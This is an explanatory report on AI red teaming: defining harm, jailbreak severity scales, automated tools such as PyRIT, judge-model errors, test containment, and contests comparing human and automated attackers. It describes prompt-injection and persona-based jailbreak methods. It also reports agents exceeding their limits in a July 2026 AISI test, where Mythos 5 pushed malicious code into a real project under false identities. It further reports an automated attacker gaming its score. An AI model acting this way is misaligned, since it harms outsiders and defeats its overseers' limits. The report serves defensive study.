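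Chouldechova and colleagues accept a comparison between risks if the test requests reflect what people send to the product in real use. Suppose that a million emails include 100 with the scammer's hidden line and 2,000 with instructions about medicines. At the rates in the example, the assistant would show 18 malicious links and leave out 120 instructions, so the harm finding now looks more urgent. However, past use is a poor guide to attacks, because scammers will send more hidden lines once they learn that the trick works. It is a fair guide to accidents, since bad summaries won't lead clinics to send more messages.

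### How practitioners decide what counts as harm

Somebody has to decide which replies count as failures before calculating any rate. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of prompts for red teaming. Twenty treated the job as finding prompts that break a model, and wanted to test as widely as possible. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content, and measured success against existing labels.

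Several participants had trouble judging individual replies. Two weren't sure whether a model's reply containing the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song infringed copyright. A researcher working abroad didn't know how to classify questions about smoking cannabis, because the law there differed from his home country's. Another participant described a model that answers a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional ones. A tester could count this as a failure because the model engaged with the request, or as harmless because the bomb wouldn't work. Bomb-making instructions are a typical target for attackers, so this uncertainty affects tests for deliberate attacks as well as accidental harm.

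Ten of the 22 participants reused an existing set of prompts, and they usually adopted its definition of harm as well. One of them disagreed with a widely used set, HarmBench, about what infringes copyright and removed 100 prompts from it. He may have been right, but a success rate on the remaining prompts would no longer be comparable with one on the full set. Participants who made their own sets also had to decide what to include. One team studying stigma kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

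Nineteen of the 22 tested single prompts rather than conversations, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. The lack of outside experts makes the disagreements less surprising, since a copyright lawyer, for example, might have quickly settled the question about song lyrics.

Fifteen of the participants were doctoral students, only three came from industry, and all had a background in computer science. Company red teams with written policies and access to lawyers may judge replies more consistently. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people make important decisions about harm without much guidance, but not that well-briefed experts would still disagree.

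### Misuse of AI for hacking

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write ransomware and uses it to lock a hospital's files. The attacker hasn't broken into the chatbot or stolen anything from its owner, so by one definition this is a harmful output. But judging whether the ransomware works takes a security specialist. It is also hard to judge a request's purpose from its subject because, according to OpenAI, attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques.

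*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, a company that tests models for AI developers, businesses and governments, grades conversations. Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. They first judge how harmful the user's request is before seeing the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm by asking what the user would still have to supply. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation of an attack does, because the user only has to aim the code at a target instead of writing it first.

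The two scores together determine whether a finding is medium, high or critical. If the model supplies a working vulnerability scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked for help checking their own code, but critical when the user has named a victim. Graders score the conversation as a whole because an attacker may split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, which matters because defenders' requests can look like attacks, as Scale Labs found when it examined 2,390 real interactions from a student cyber-defence competition.

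In September 2026 Scale tested six models with 1,849 prompts. The worst, an open-weight model, gave a prohibited reply to 44 per cent of them. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16 per cent, and the best two stayed below 1 per cent. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if the differences alarm customers. Its test, which used single prompts and a judge model, was also simpler than the one Oathout and colleagues recommend. They advise companies to test models as coding agents and have security experts judge what the agents build. The large gap between the models is probably real, but the percentages don't show how many replies would have helped a capable attacker.

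Separate scores for request and reply would also be useful in harm testing, but a team couldn't reuse Scale's rules for combining them. Scale treats a dangerous reply as less serious when the request was innocent, whereas an innocent request makes the failure more serious when a chatbot describes methods of self-harm. A single formula would have to change how it scores innocent requests depending on the type of harm.

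### What a shared severity scale would need

Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and AI companies are trying to build something similar for jailbreaks. Anthropic has published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The company first proposed such a framework in June 2026 and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, also proposed a CVSS-style rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the forum's rating is based on what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

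Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it.

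Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover this flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says more generally that a capability that is advanced today may become routine defensive practice. Severity ratings for hacking misuse therefore need a date and occasional revision.

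This scale rates only what attackers gain. If the email assistant leaves out the clinic's warning, nobody gains any capability. Under Anthropic's rules, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so a failure that could put a patient in hospital would get the lowest rating. The scale doesn't fit the FFmpeg flaw either, because that attack involved no jailbreak. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. These categories are broader, but they still don't cover the harm to the bereaved airline customer.

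A scale for both kinds of finding would have to start with how many people a failure could affect, how badly, and whether they could recover. It would also need separate measures of likelihood for accidents and attacks. The natural measure for accidents is the failure rate in ordinary use, and for attacks it is the effort or money an attacker must spend. An attacker's spending can't measure the likelihood of an accident, such as a patient getting a bad summary, because nobody is trying to cause it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the four models it tested could be jailbroken for under $300 each, while the other two withstood the attacks.

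Combining a price and a failure rate into one number would require forecasting how many people will attack the product, and that forecast is probably the least certain figure of all. Showing both measures and letting someone weigh them would be more honest. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that tests of dangerous capabilities state the harmful outcome, the person who might cause it, the tools that person already has and the obstacle the model removes. A rater could record the outcome and the person for any finding, as Microsoft's failure scheme already does, and record the tools and the obstacle only for attacks.

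Raters would also need agreed examples to compare new findings with. An organisation might decide that leaking a thousand home addresses is as serious as giving one patient advice that leads to a hospital stay. This is a value judgement, and a bank and a hospital may reasonably make it differently. Security ratings also depend on value judgements, because they put a stolen file and a crashed server on one scale even though the damage is of different kinds, but security teams have had longer to agree on what the numbers mean.

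A fairly simple experiment could show whether a shared scale works. An organisation would collect perhaps a hundred findings, half of them security flaws and half harmful outputs, and ask several panels to rate their severity independently. Each panel would include security engineers and people who know the harms, such as clinicians. The organisation would then check whether the panels agreed on which was worse, a leak or a harmful answer, about as often as they agreed on which of two leaks was worse. It could later compare the ratings with the complaints, losses and injuries that followed from faults it had left unrepaired. Microsoft could readily try this because it already rates both kinds of finding on one scale. If the panels agreed only within each kind, a manager would have to choose between two separate lists, which two specialist teams could supply as well as one joint team.

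## What to automate and what to test by hand

A team that can't yet agree whether a reply is harmful can't leave that decision to software, but software may still do other parts of the work, such as writing attacks. For example, a language model can spend a night writing a thousand questions that bereaved passengers might ask, and still be a bad judge of which answers would mislead them.

### An automated test, step by step

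Microsoft (2024) released the open-source Python Risk Identification Tool (PyRIT) to help security professionals test generative AI. An airline could use it to check whether its assistant promises refunds that the airline doesn't owe.

1. Set a goal. A tester defines the failure: the assistant tells a passenger that a refund is due when the airline's policy says otherwise. The tester adds a few examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies.
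2. Generate prompts. PyRIT accepts either a fixed list of prompts or a template, as SecurityWeek reported at the launch. The airline's template might have gaps for the relative who died, the fare and the date of the flight.
3. Vary them. Components called converters change a prompt's form, for instance by encoding it, and a language model can reword it. Twenty questions in five languages, each with four wordings, make 400 prompts.
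4. Send them. Because replies vary, the software might send each prompt 10 times and collect 4,000 replies. It can also hold longer conversations, in which a second model reads each reply and writes the next message.
5. Score the replies. A simple program can look for particular words, or a judge model can compare each reply with the tester's definition.
6. Send doubtful replies to people. "You may well qualify" isn't quite a promise, but a bereaved customer could easily take it as one. PyRIT can save the whole exchange, so a reviewer can see what led to the reply.

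Once the developers have changed the assistant, the airline can run the same test again and compare the results.

In PyRIT's most complex attacks, half a dozen models write and refine the messages over several turns. The attacking model may be a version without the usual safeguards, since an ordinary model might refuse to help.

### PyRIT in late 2026, and other tools for testing agents

By early December 2026 PyRIT had reached version 1.2.1, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT* page. It has a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand, and a programming framework for building new tests. It connects to models from most large developers. It can also test a finished application, if necessary by operating a web browser as a customer would. Rubinlake's *PyRIT* profile dates version 1.0 to July 2026 and counts about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days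 to the end of September. There are probably far fewer users than that, because companies' automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because their words may not match their actions. The airline's assistant could tell a passenger that it can't issue a refund and then issue one anyway. A test that checks only the reply would miss the refund, so the scoring program also has to check the payment records.

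Microsoft sells the AI Red Teaming Agent, a hosted service built on PyRIT. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced the first preview in April 2025, and in November Microsoft (2025) extended the service from models to agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for agentic AI red teaming* examines whether PyRIT can prepare, run, analyse and report attacks on agents, and what it would need in order to do so fully.

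An anonymous wiki's entry on *PyRIT* recommends other tools for different jobs: garak for its fixed library of attacks, Promptfoo for showing which tests a product passes or fails after a change, and Mindgard for continuous testing as a managed service. These distinctions are already blurring, since Rubinlake reports that PyRIT 1.0 adopted some of garak's techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own version of a tool called Petri, which makes up realistic responses from an agent's tools, so the agent can appear to send an email or change a file without affecting anything outside the test.

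### What software does better

The most obvious advantage of automation is volume. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that Microsoft had so many AI products, which could fail in so many ways, that testing them entirely by hand became impractical. Automating tests with PyRIT let their team cover more risks and find serious weaknesses faster.

Software is also better than people at repetition. A rare fault may take hundreds of tries to find, and few people could send the same question 300 times and read every answer with equal care. Retesting is just as tedious, because if the airline changes its assistant every week, someone has to repeat last week's tests in case a new fix has undone an earlier one.

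*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, by three Infosys employees (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), adds that manual testing can be inconsistent and miss some lines of attack. In one study it cites, software that generated tests as it ran found substantially more unsafe behaviour than a fixed set of tests did. The review also warns that prompts must suit the product. A banking chatbot that refuses 10,000 questions about explosives may still give customers dangerous advice about loans.

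The last argument for automation is that it can protect testers' health. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, accept that reading disturbing material can cause secondary trauma and that writing attack after attack is tiring. The work can be especially hard on people from marginalised groups, whose employers may expect them to draw on their own experience of abuse. If software handles the obvious cases, testers don't have to read all of them.

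### What people notice

Software can't easily test for a harm that nobody has described. Microsoft's testers sometimes have to define a new kind of harm before anyone can measure it, as when they first asked whether a model could talk people into scams. Bullwinkel and colleagues think people must also decide which risks come first and design attacks that combine several parts of a system. They also want testers to ask whether a reply makes them uncomfortable. Discomfort is a reason to keep looking, even if the tester can't yet write a rule for what is wrong.

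People also need to do some of the judging. In early 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues found that judge models worked well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Models have improved a great deal since, so some of those judgements may now be safe to automate. A team can find out by having specialists grade a few hundred replies and comparing their grades with the model's.

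Cultural knowledge is another reason to involve people. Zhang and colleagues point to social media platforms, which automated much of their moderation. The software removed permitted pictures of women breastfeeding, and Facebook failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. A red team that uses the same automated judge everywhere could also flag acceptable outputs and miss harmful ones.

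Microsoft's tests of how chatbots respond to users in distress require most of these human skills at once. The testers held long conversations in which they played several kinds of user, including people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental-health advice or spoke of self-harm. The right reply depends on who the user is and what has already been said. Suppose a widower writes to a chatbot every evening. "I'm always here for you" may comfort him on the first night, but after a month of such replies he may have stopped ringing his friends. A judge that scored each reply separately could pass all of them.

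Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how they set up these tests but publish no results. Their account is a good argument for involving psychologists and doctors in the design, but it can't show how often people catch dangerous replies that a judge model would miss.

Zhang and colleagues are also concerned about who controls the work. When platforms automated moderation, managers expected the remaining moderators to keep up with faster systems, often without giving them more support. False alarms also gave moderators more to review. Many left, and some sued. Zhang and colleagues fear that red teams will have the same problems if companies treat human time only as a cost. They want testers to decide where software helps, such as by producing variations on an expert's prompt or making a disturbing picture look less realistic. New testers could train on material that gradually becomes more severe.

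This is an argument by analogy, since Zhang and colleagues didn't compare red teams with and without such control. The analogy best fits people who review what an automated test has flagged, because their queue is much like a moderator's, and is weaker for testers who invent their own attacks and can choose what to look at next.

### A mixed approach

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried to give automated attacks some of the variety that human testers bring. They began with RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful prompts by combining a category of risk with a style of attack. They then added personas, short descriptions of imaginary people, and had a language model rewrite each prompt from a persona's point of view. Some personas were expert attackers, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor.

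They ran the program against six models, using up to 150 starting prompts. The table gives averages for some of the versions they tried. The variety score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Personas | Attack success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One expert, a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| One ordinary user, a stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
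| Experts generated to suit each prompt | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users generated to suit each prompt | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas made the attacks more successful, and Deng and colleagues think this is because those personas came with a motive and relevant skills. Details of everyday life mostly made the wording more varied, which doesn't necessarily uncover more kinds of failure, since a yoga instructor and a plumber can ask for the same forbidden thing in different words. GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the replies, so the success rates also depend on a single model.

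The results for ordinary users are weak evidence about accidental harm, because the starting prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a model ought to refuse. Even the stay-at-home mother persona started from an attacker's request. A test for accidental harm would start from questions that such a person might innocently ask.

Deng and colleagues then let people write the personas. Eleven practitioners spent 10 minutes attacking a model by hand, 10 minutes using RainbowPlus-style categories, and 30 minutes writing personas and editing the prompts the software produced from them. All said the software's suggestions included directions they wouldn't have thought of. Several used the suggestions for brainstorming and took only the general idea.

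Participants who edited the prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). This suggests that testers should spend their time improving a promising attack instead of inventing more personas. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only 11 participants and someone close to success had more reason to keep editing. Everyone also used the three methods in the same order, so practice may explain some of their results with personas.

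Ten of the 11 participants wrote a persona based on themselves, but some then held back from harmful requests. One said writing "I" felt too close. An invented character gave testers some distance from the material, which may protect them, but it also took the test further from anyone's real experience. Another participant noticed that the rewritten prompts usually sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than like a member. Deng and colleagues advise testers to describe a persona's circumstances instead of supposed group traits, and to have community members check personas when the stakes are high. The participants generally thought the tool should not replace human testers.

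### Four questions for dividing the work

These arguments suggest a fairly simple procedure for each risk that a team wants to test.

1. Is the harm already defined? If it isn't, people should explore the product until they can write a rule with examples. Automating earlier would produce a large number of scores that nobody could interpret.
2. Can a program check the result? If a file has left the system or a payment has gone through, an ordinary program can record it, and the team doesn't need a judge model.
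3. Are there many variants? If wording, language or repetition could change the result, software should generate and send the prompts. If there are only a few cases, a person can try them all.
4. Does judging need an expert or a native speaker? If so, that person should help write the rule and grade at least a sample of the replies, even if software does everything else.

The answers can differ within one test. For example, software may be the best way to send the prompts even if only a doctor can judge the replies. The table applies the questions to four risks.

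| Risk | Harm defined? | Program can check? | Many variants? | Expert or native speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email assistant leaks private data | Yes | Yes, if testers plant the data | Yes | Seldom |
| A chatbot produces hate speech in several languages | Mostly | Only in part | Yes | A native speaker for each language |
| A chatbot responds badly to a user in distress | Partly | No | Yes, over long conversations | Clinicians |
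| A product contains outdated software | Yes | Yes | Few | A security engineer, to confirm the danger |

The email leak is the best candidate for automation. Testers can fill a test mailbox with invented messages and put a unique code in one of them. Software then sends the mailbox hundreds of emails with hidden instructions and searches everything the assistant sends out for the code. This check raises almost no false alarms, but it misses leaks that don't copy the code, such as a message that reveals the subject of a confidential meeting, so a person should read some of the outgoing messages that passed. A person should also think up the next kind of attack when the current ones stop working.

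For hate speech, software can write and translate the prompts, and a judge model can do the first round of grading. Translated prompts alone will miss some abuse, because some insults exist in only one language and some otherwise harmless words are insults in a particular place. Srivastava and colleagues cite a Chinese-language test set that exposed weaknesses that English-centred sets had missed. Native speakers should add their own prompts and grade enough replies to show how well the judge does in each language, since good results in English don't help Telugu speakers if the judge does badly in Telugu.

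Clinicians and testers should first test by hand how the model responds to users in distress, so they can work out which replies are dangerous and how conversations go wrong. Software can then replay the opening messages whenever the developers change the model, and can vary details such as the user's age. It can also play the user, as in Anthropic's tests. But the clinicians should read whole conversations, because a summary or a score may leave out an important change in the conversation.

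An ordinary scanner can find outdated software by comparing the version of each component with a list of known flaws, and it can repeat the check every night. Using linguists or a judge model for this would be a waste. Finding out what an attacker could do with an old component, as Microsoft's testers did for the video-processing service, takes more skill, though an AI agent might now be able to do much of it.

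### What a judge model's errors do to the results

Suppose an automated test produces 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The judge model correctly flags 90 of these. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 harmless replies, which is 495. People then have to review 585 replies, only about 15 per cent of which are harmful, and they never see the other 10 harmful replies.

The judge is still useful because it saves reviewers time. At a minute per reply, reviewing the 585 it flagged takes about 10 hours, whereas reading all 10,000 would take 167. But a manager who reported the judge's figures without human review would say that 5.85 per cent of replies were harmful, when the true figure is 1 per cent.

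Srivastava and colleagues call a harmless reply that the judge flags a false positive, and a harmful reply that it passes a false negative. Which error matters more depends on the purpose of the test. A red team will usually want a judge that flags too much, because a false positive takes a reviewer a minute to check, while a false negative could leave a dangerous fault in the product.

The number of harmful replies also affects how useful the flags are. The table uses the same judge throughout.

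| Harmful replies in 10,000 | Caught | Wrongly flagged | People review | Harmful share of those | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 1,350 | 67% | 100 |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | about 509 | 2% | 1 |

As a product gets safer, more of the flagged replies that reviewers check are false alarms, and reviewers may start approving replies without reading them properly. The number of flags also becomes a poor measure of progress. If developers halve the harmful replies from 100 to 50, the flags fall only 7 per cent, from 585 to about 543, and the manager might conclude that the repair had barely worked.

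Automated attacks that retry until they succeed are more likely to produce false positives. Suppose an attacking model rewrites its prompt up to 20 times and stops when the judge flags a reply as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 20 harmless replies is 64 per cent. A person should confirm such successes before the team counts them.

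The 10 missed replies are harder to find. They could easily be the most serious cases, because a patient may believe a plausible medical error that the judge model also misses. Only about one in 940 of the 9,415 replies that the judge passed is harmful, so a reviewer who reads 300 of them at random has a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one. It is better to test the judge on replies that experts have already graded. With 200 known harmful replies, a team could estimate a 90 per cent detection rate to within about four percentage points. These replies should resemble those from the real test, since a judge that detects crude threats may still miss a wrong dose.

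The judge saves reviewers time, but it also makes the disturbing material they see much more concentrated. About one in six replies in their pile is harmful, compared with one in a hundred of the original 10,000, while the total amount of disturbing material they see falls slightly. Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to be able to step away from such work and to have mental health support, and both remain necessary after automation.

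### Why automated testers need containment

An agent that looks for its own ways to attack a system can affect people outside the test. This happened in July 2026, when AISI was measuring how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks, a task much like automated red teaming.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A project maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

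AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of their test environment. AISI also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a set-up mistake made the challenge seem impossible to solve in the intended way. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. Their actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

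A clearer instruction would probably have helped, but might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools and no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, although it often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

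Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would normally appear in the main instructions, not in a summary, so 3 in 25 isn't a fair estimate of how often a well-written rule would fail. But several other models also attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm when asked, so written rules of engagement can't replace a technical barrier.

Mistakes in the test environment cause similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed some of the relevant tests. It then ran a simple scan over roughly 481 million records and had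 Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Software was the only practical way to search so many records, but the search took place after the agents had already acted.

AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the cybertesting incident. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designed them. It could then resume most of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

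Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, give the agent as few permissions as possible, use passwords that expire quickly, and practise an emergency shutdown.

Containment can make a test less realistic. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of their analysis because it so often recognised that it was in a simulation. A model that behaves well in an obvious simulation may behave differently elsewhere. This is a serious problem for research into what the most capable agents might do, but a smaller one for most product tests, which don't need the whole internet. The airline can test refunds on a copy of its system that records each payment without making it. The makers of the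 email assistant can connect it to a mail server that accepts every message and delivers none, so testers can read what the assistant tried to send.

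## Experiments comparing people with automated attackers

Researchers have seldom compared how well people and software attack the same system. Only 12 per cent of the assessments listed in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of AI agents that do security work, compared the agents with people. The main comparisons all involve attackers trying to extract a secret, break into a network or take control of an agent, so they are better evidence about security testing than about harm testing, which often involves no attacker.

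### Puzzles with a hidden answer

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, a user wins by getting a language model to reveal a secret string of characters. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of the site's records, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges.

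Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, against 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand. Among users who automated, those who relied entirely on software succeeded more often (76.9 per cent) than those who also worked by hand (63.1 per cent). Mulla and colleagues still recommend combining the two, with people supplying the ideas and software trying the variations. Their figures don't support that advice, but they don't refute it either, because some users may have turned to software only after failing by hand.

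Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. These times were measured from a user's first attempt, so they exclude any time spent writing a program beforehand. Mulla and colleagues also point out that people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes.

Skill could explain much of the gap in success rates between automated and manual attacks, because users chose their own method, and someone who can write an attacking program probably knows more about language models than the average visitor. Only about one in 20 pairings of a user with a challenge involved any automation. Easier challenges don't explain the gap. Judging by their success rate on each challenge, manual users would have solved about 48 per cent if they had faced the same mix of challenges as the users who automated.

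Persistence could also explain much of the difference. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8. Mulla and colleagues also classified sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, using a trained classifier and language models to help sort the rest. A visitor who lost interest after three tries was therefore counted as a manual failure. To separate the effect of the method from that of the person, researchers would have to ask the same people to attack both manually and with automation.

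A guarded string is a fair stand-in for a password or a customer record, so these results are relevant to testing for leaks. They are much less relevant to harm testing, because the website confirms correct answers. A tester gets no such confirmation when an airline's assistant invents a refund policy. A program could ask about bereavement fares 472 times and get a confident reply each time, without any way to tell which replies were false.

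Newer models do well on puzzles of this kind. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites AIRTBench, a 2025 benchmark of 70 challenges. The best models solved up to 61 per cent of them and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on difficult ones, though that advantage applies only to challenges the models can solve.

### A contest against a search program

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They could compare human attackers with an automated one in 29 scenarios. In each, an AI agent had an ordinary office task, and the attacker used prompt injection to try to divert it.

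The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants. The top seven shared $14,600, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned a further $200. The automated attacker used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and improve attacks, with up to 800 queries in each scenario. A program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted, and human judges heard appeals from contestants who thought the program was wrong.

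Whether people outperformed the software depends on whether they are judged as a group, by the best individual or by a typical one. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the software succeeded in 69 per cent. But this compares many independent attackers with one run of one program, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have done significantly better. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the software, and the other two did worse than the software.

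Nasr and colleagues give two reasons to distrust such comparisons. First, contestants range from experts to beginners, some of whom repeat the same submission, so an average understates what a skilled attacker can do. Second, an attempt takes a person far longer than it takes a program, because a person may think for ten minutes before typing anything. Counting attempts therefore makes software look inefficient even when it finishes sooner. Contestants also chose how hard to try in each scenario, whereas the software had the same limit every time.

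Another of the automated attackers, which learned by trial and error, sometimes raised its score without achieving the real aim, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

Larger contests show that people vary widely in their skill at attacking AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long event in 2025 at which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports nearly 2,000 participants.

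*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

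A few people had a large influence on those totals. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 almost identical successful attacks from one contestant, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The contest counted them as 63 successes, but an engineer repairing the models might well count them as one weakness.

### GPT-Red and the contest's attackers

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for making defending models fail, and the defenders earned them for resisting attacks and finishing their work. The announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the model with people on a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and people in 13 per cent.

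*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a technical report, helps to explain the gap. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from 2026 with no special training as an attacker. When it had to write an attack without trying it out first, it roughly matched the contest's human attackers. It did much better when it could rehearse against the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Both rehearsal and training therefore added to the automated attackers' lead.

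The 13 per cent probably understates what people can do. Wallace and colleagues report an average attack success rate, which suggests that it measures typical contest attacks rather than the contestants' combined success. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the choice between those two measures alone decided who won. The contestants also had less practice against GPT-5.1, because the organisers added it partway through and it received fewer attempts than the other models. They didn't know which model they were attacking, whereas GPT-Red had trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models.

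The two sides had very unequal resources. The contestants competed for $40,000 and divided their efforts among 13 models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as it uses for some of its largest training runs of this type, although it can now reuse the result on every new product. OpenAI also evaluated its own system. Still, the gap between 84 and 13 is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. The best automated attackers now very probably beat the typical contestant at prompt injection in prewritten scenarios.

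Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. In this comparison, people wrote all the scenarios. GPT-Red has also had less training on long conversations, on images and on jailbreaks that produce forbidden content. Its success is therefore little guide to how well software would test a chatbot in long conversations that involve no attacker, such as those with a widower who confides in it every evening.

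Jailbreaks show a similar change. UK AISI reports that a fully automated method defeated an Anthropic safeguard that human attackers had fully defeated only once in more than 3,700 hours. AI companies still pay people to attack their models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the prompt-injection contest up to August 2026. OpenAI also plans to keep using human testers alongside GPT-Red.

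### Ten professionals on a live network

A fair comparison would give people and current models equal time or equal money. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) came close to giving them equal time, but the models it tested are now more than a year old. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's computer-science network of about 8,000 machines.

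The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work. They had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which uses a supervising model to assign tasks to other models. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. Each valid flaw earned points for its severity and for the skill needed to find and exploit it. The table shows some of the results.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
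|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

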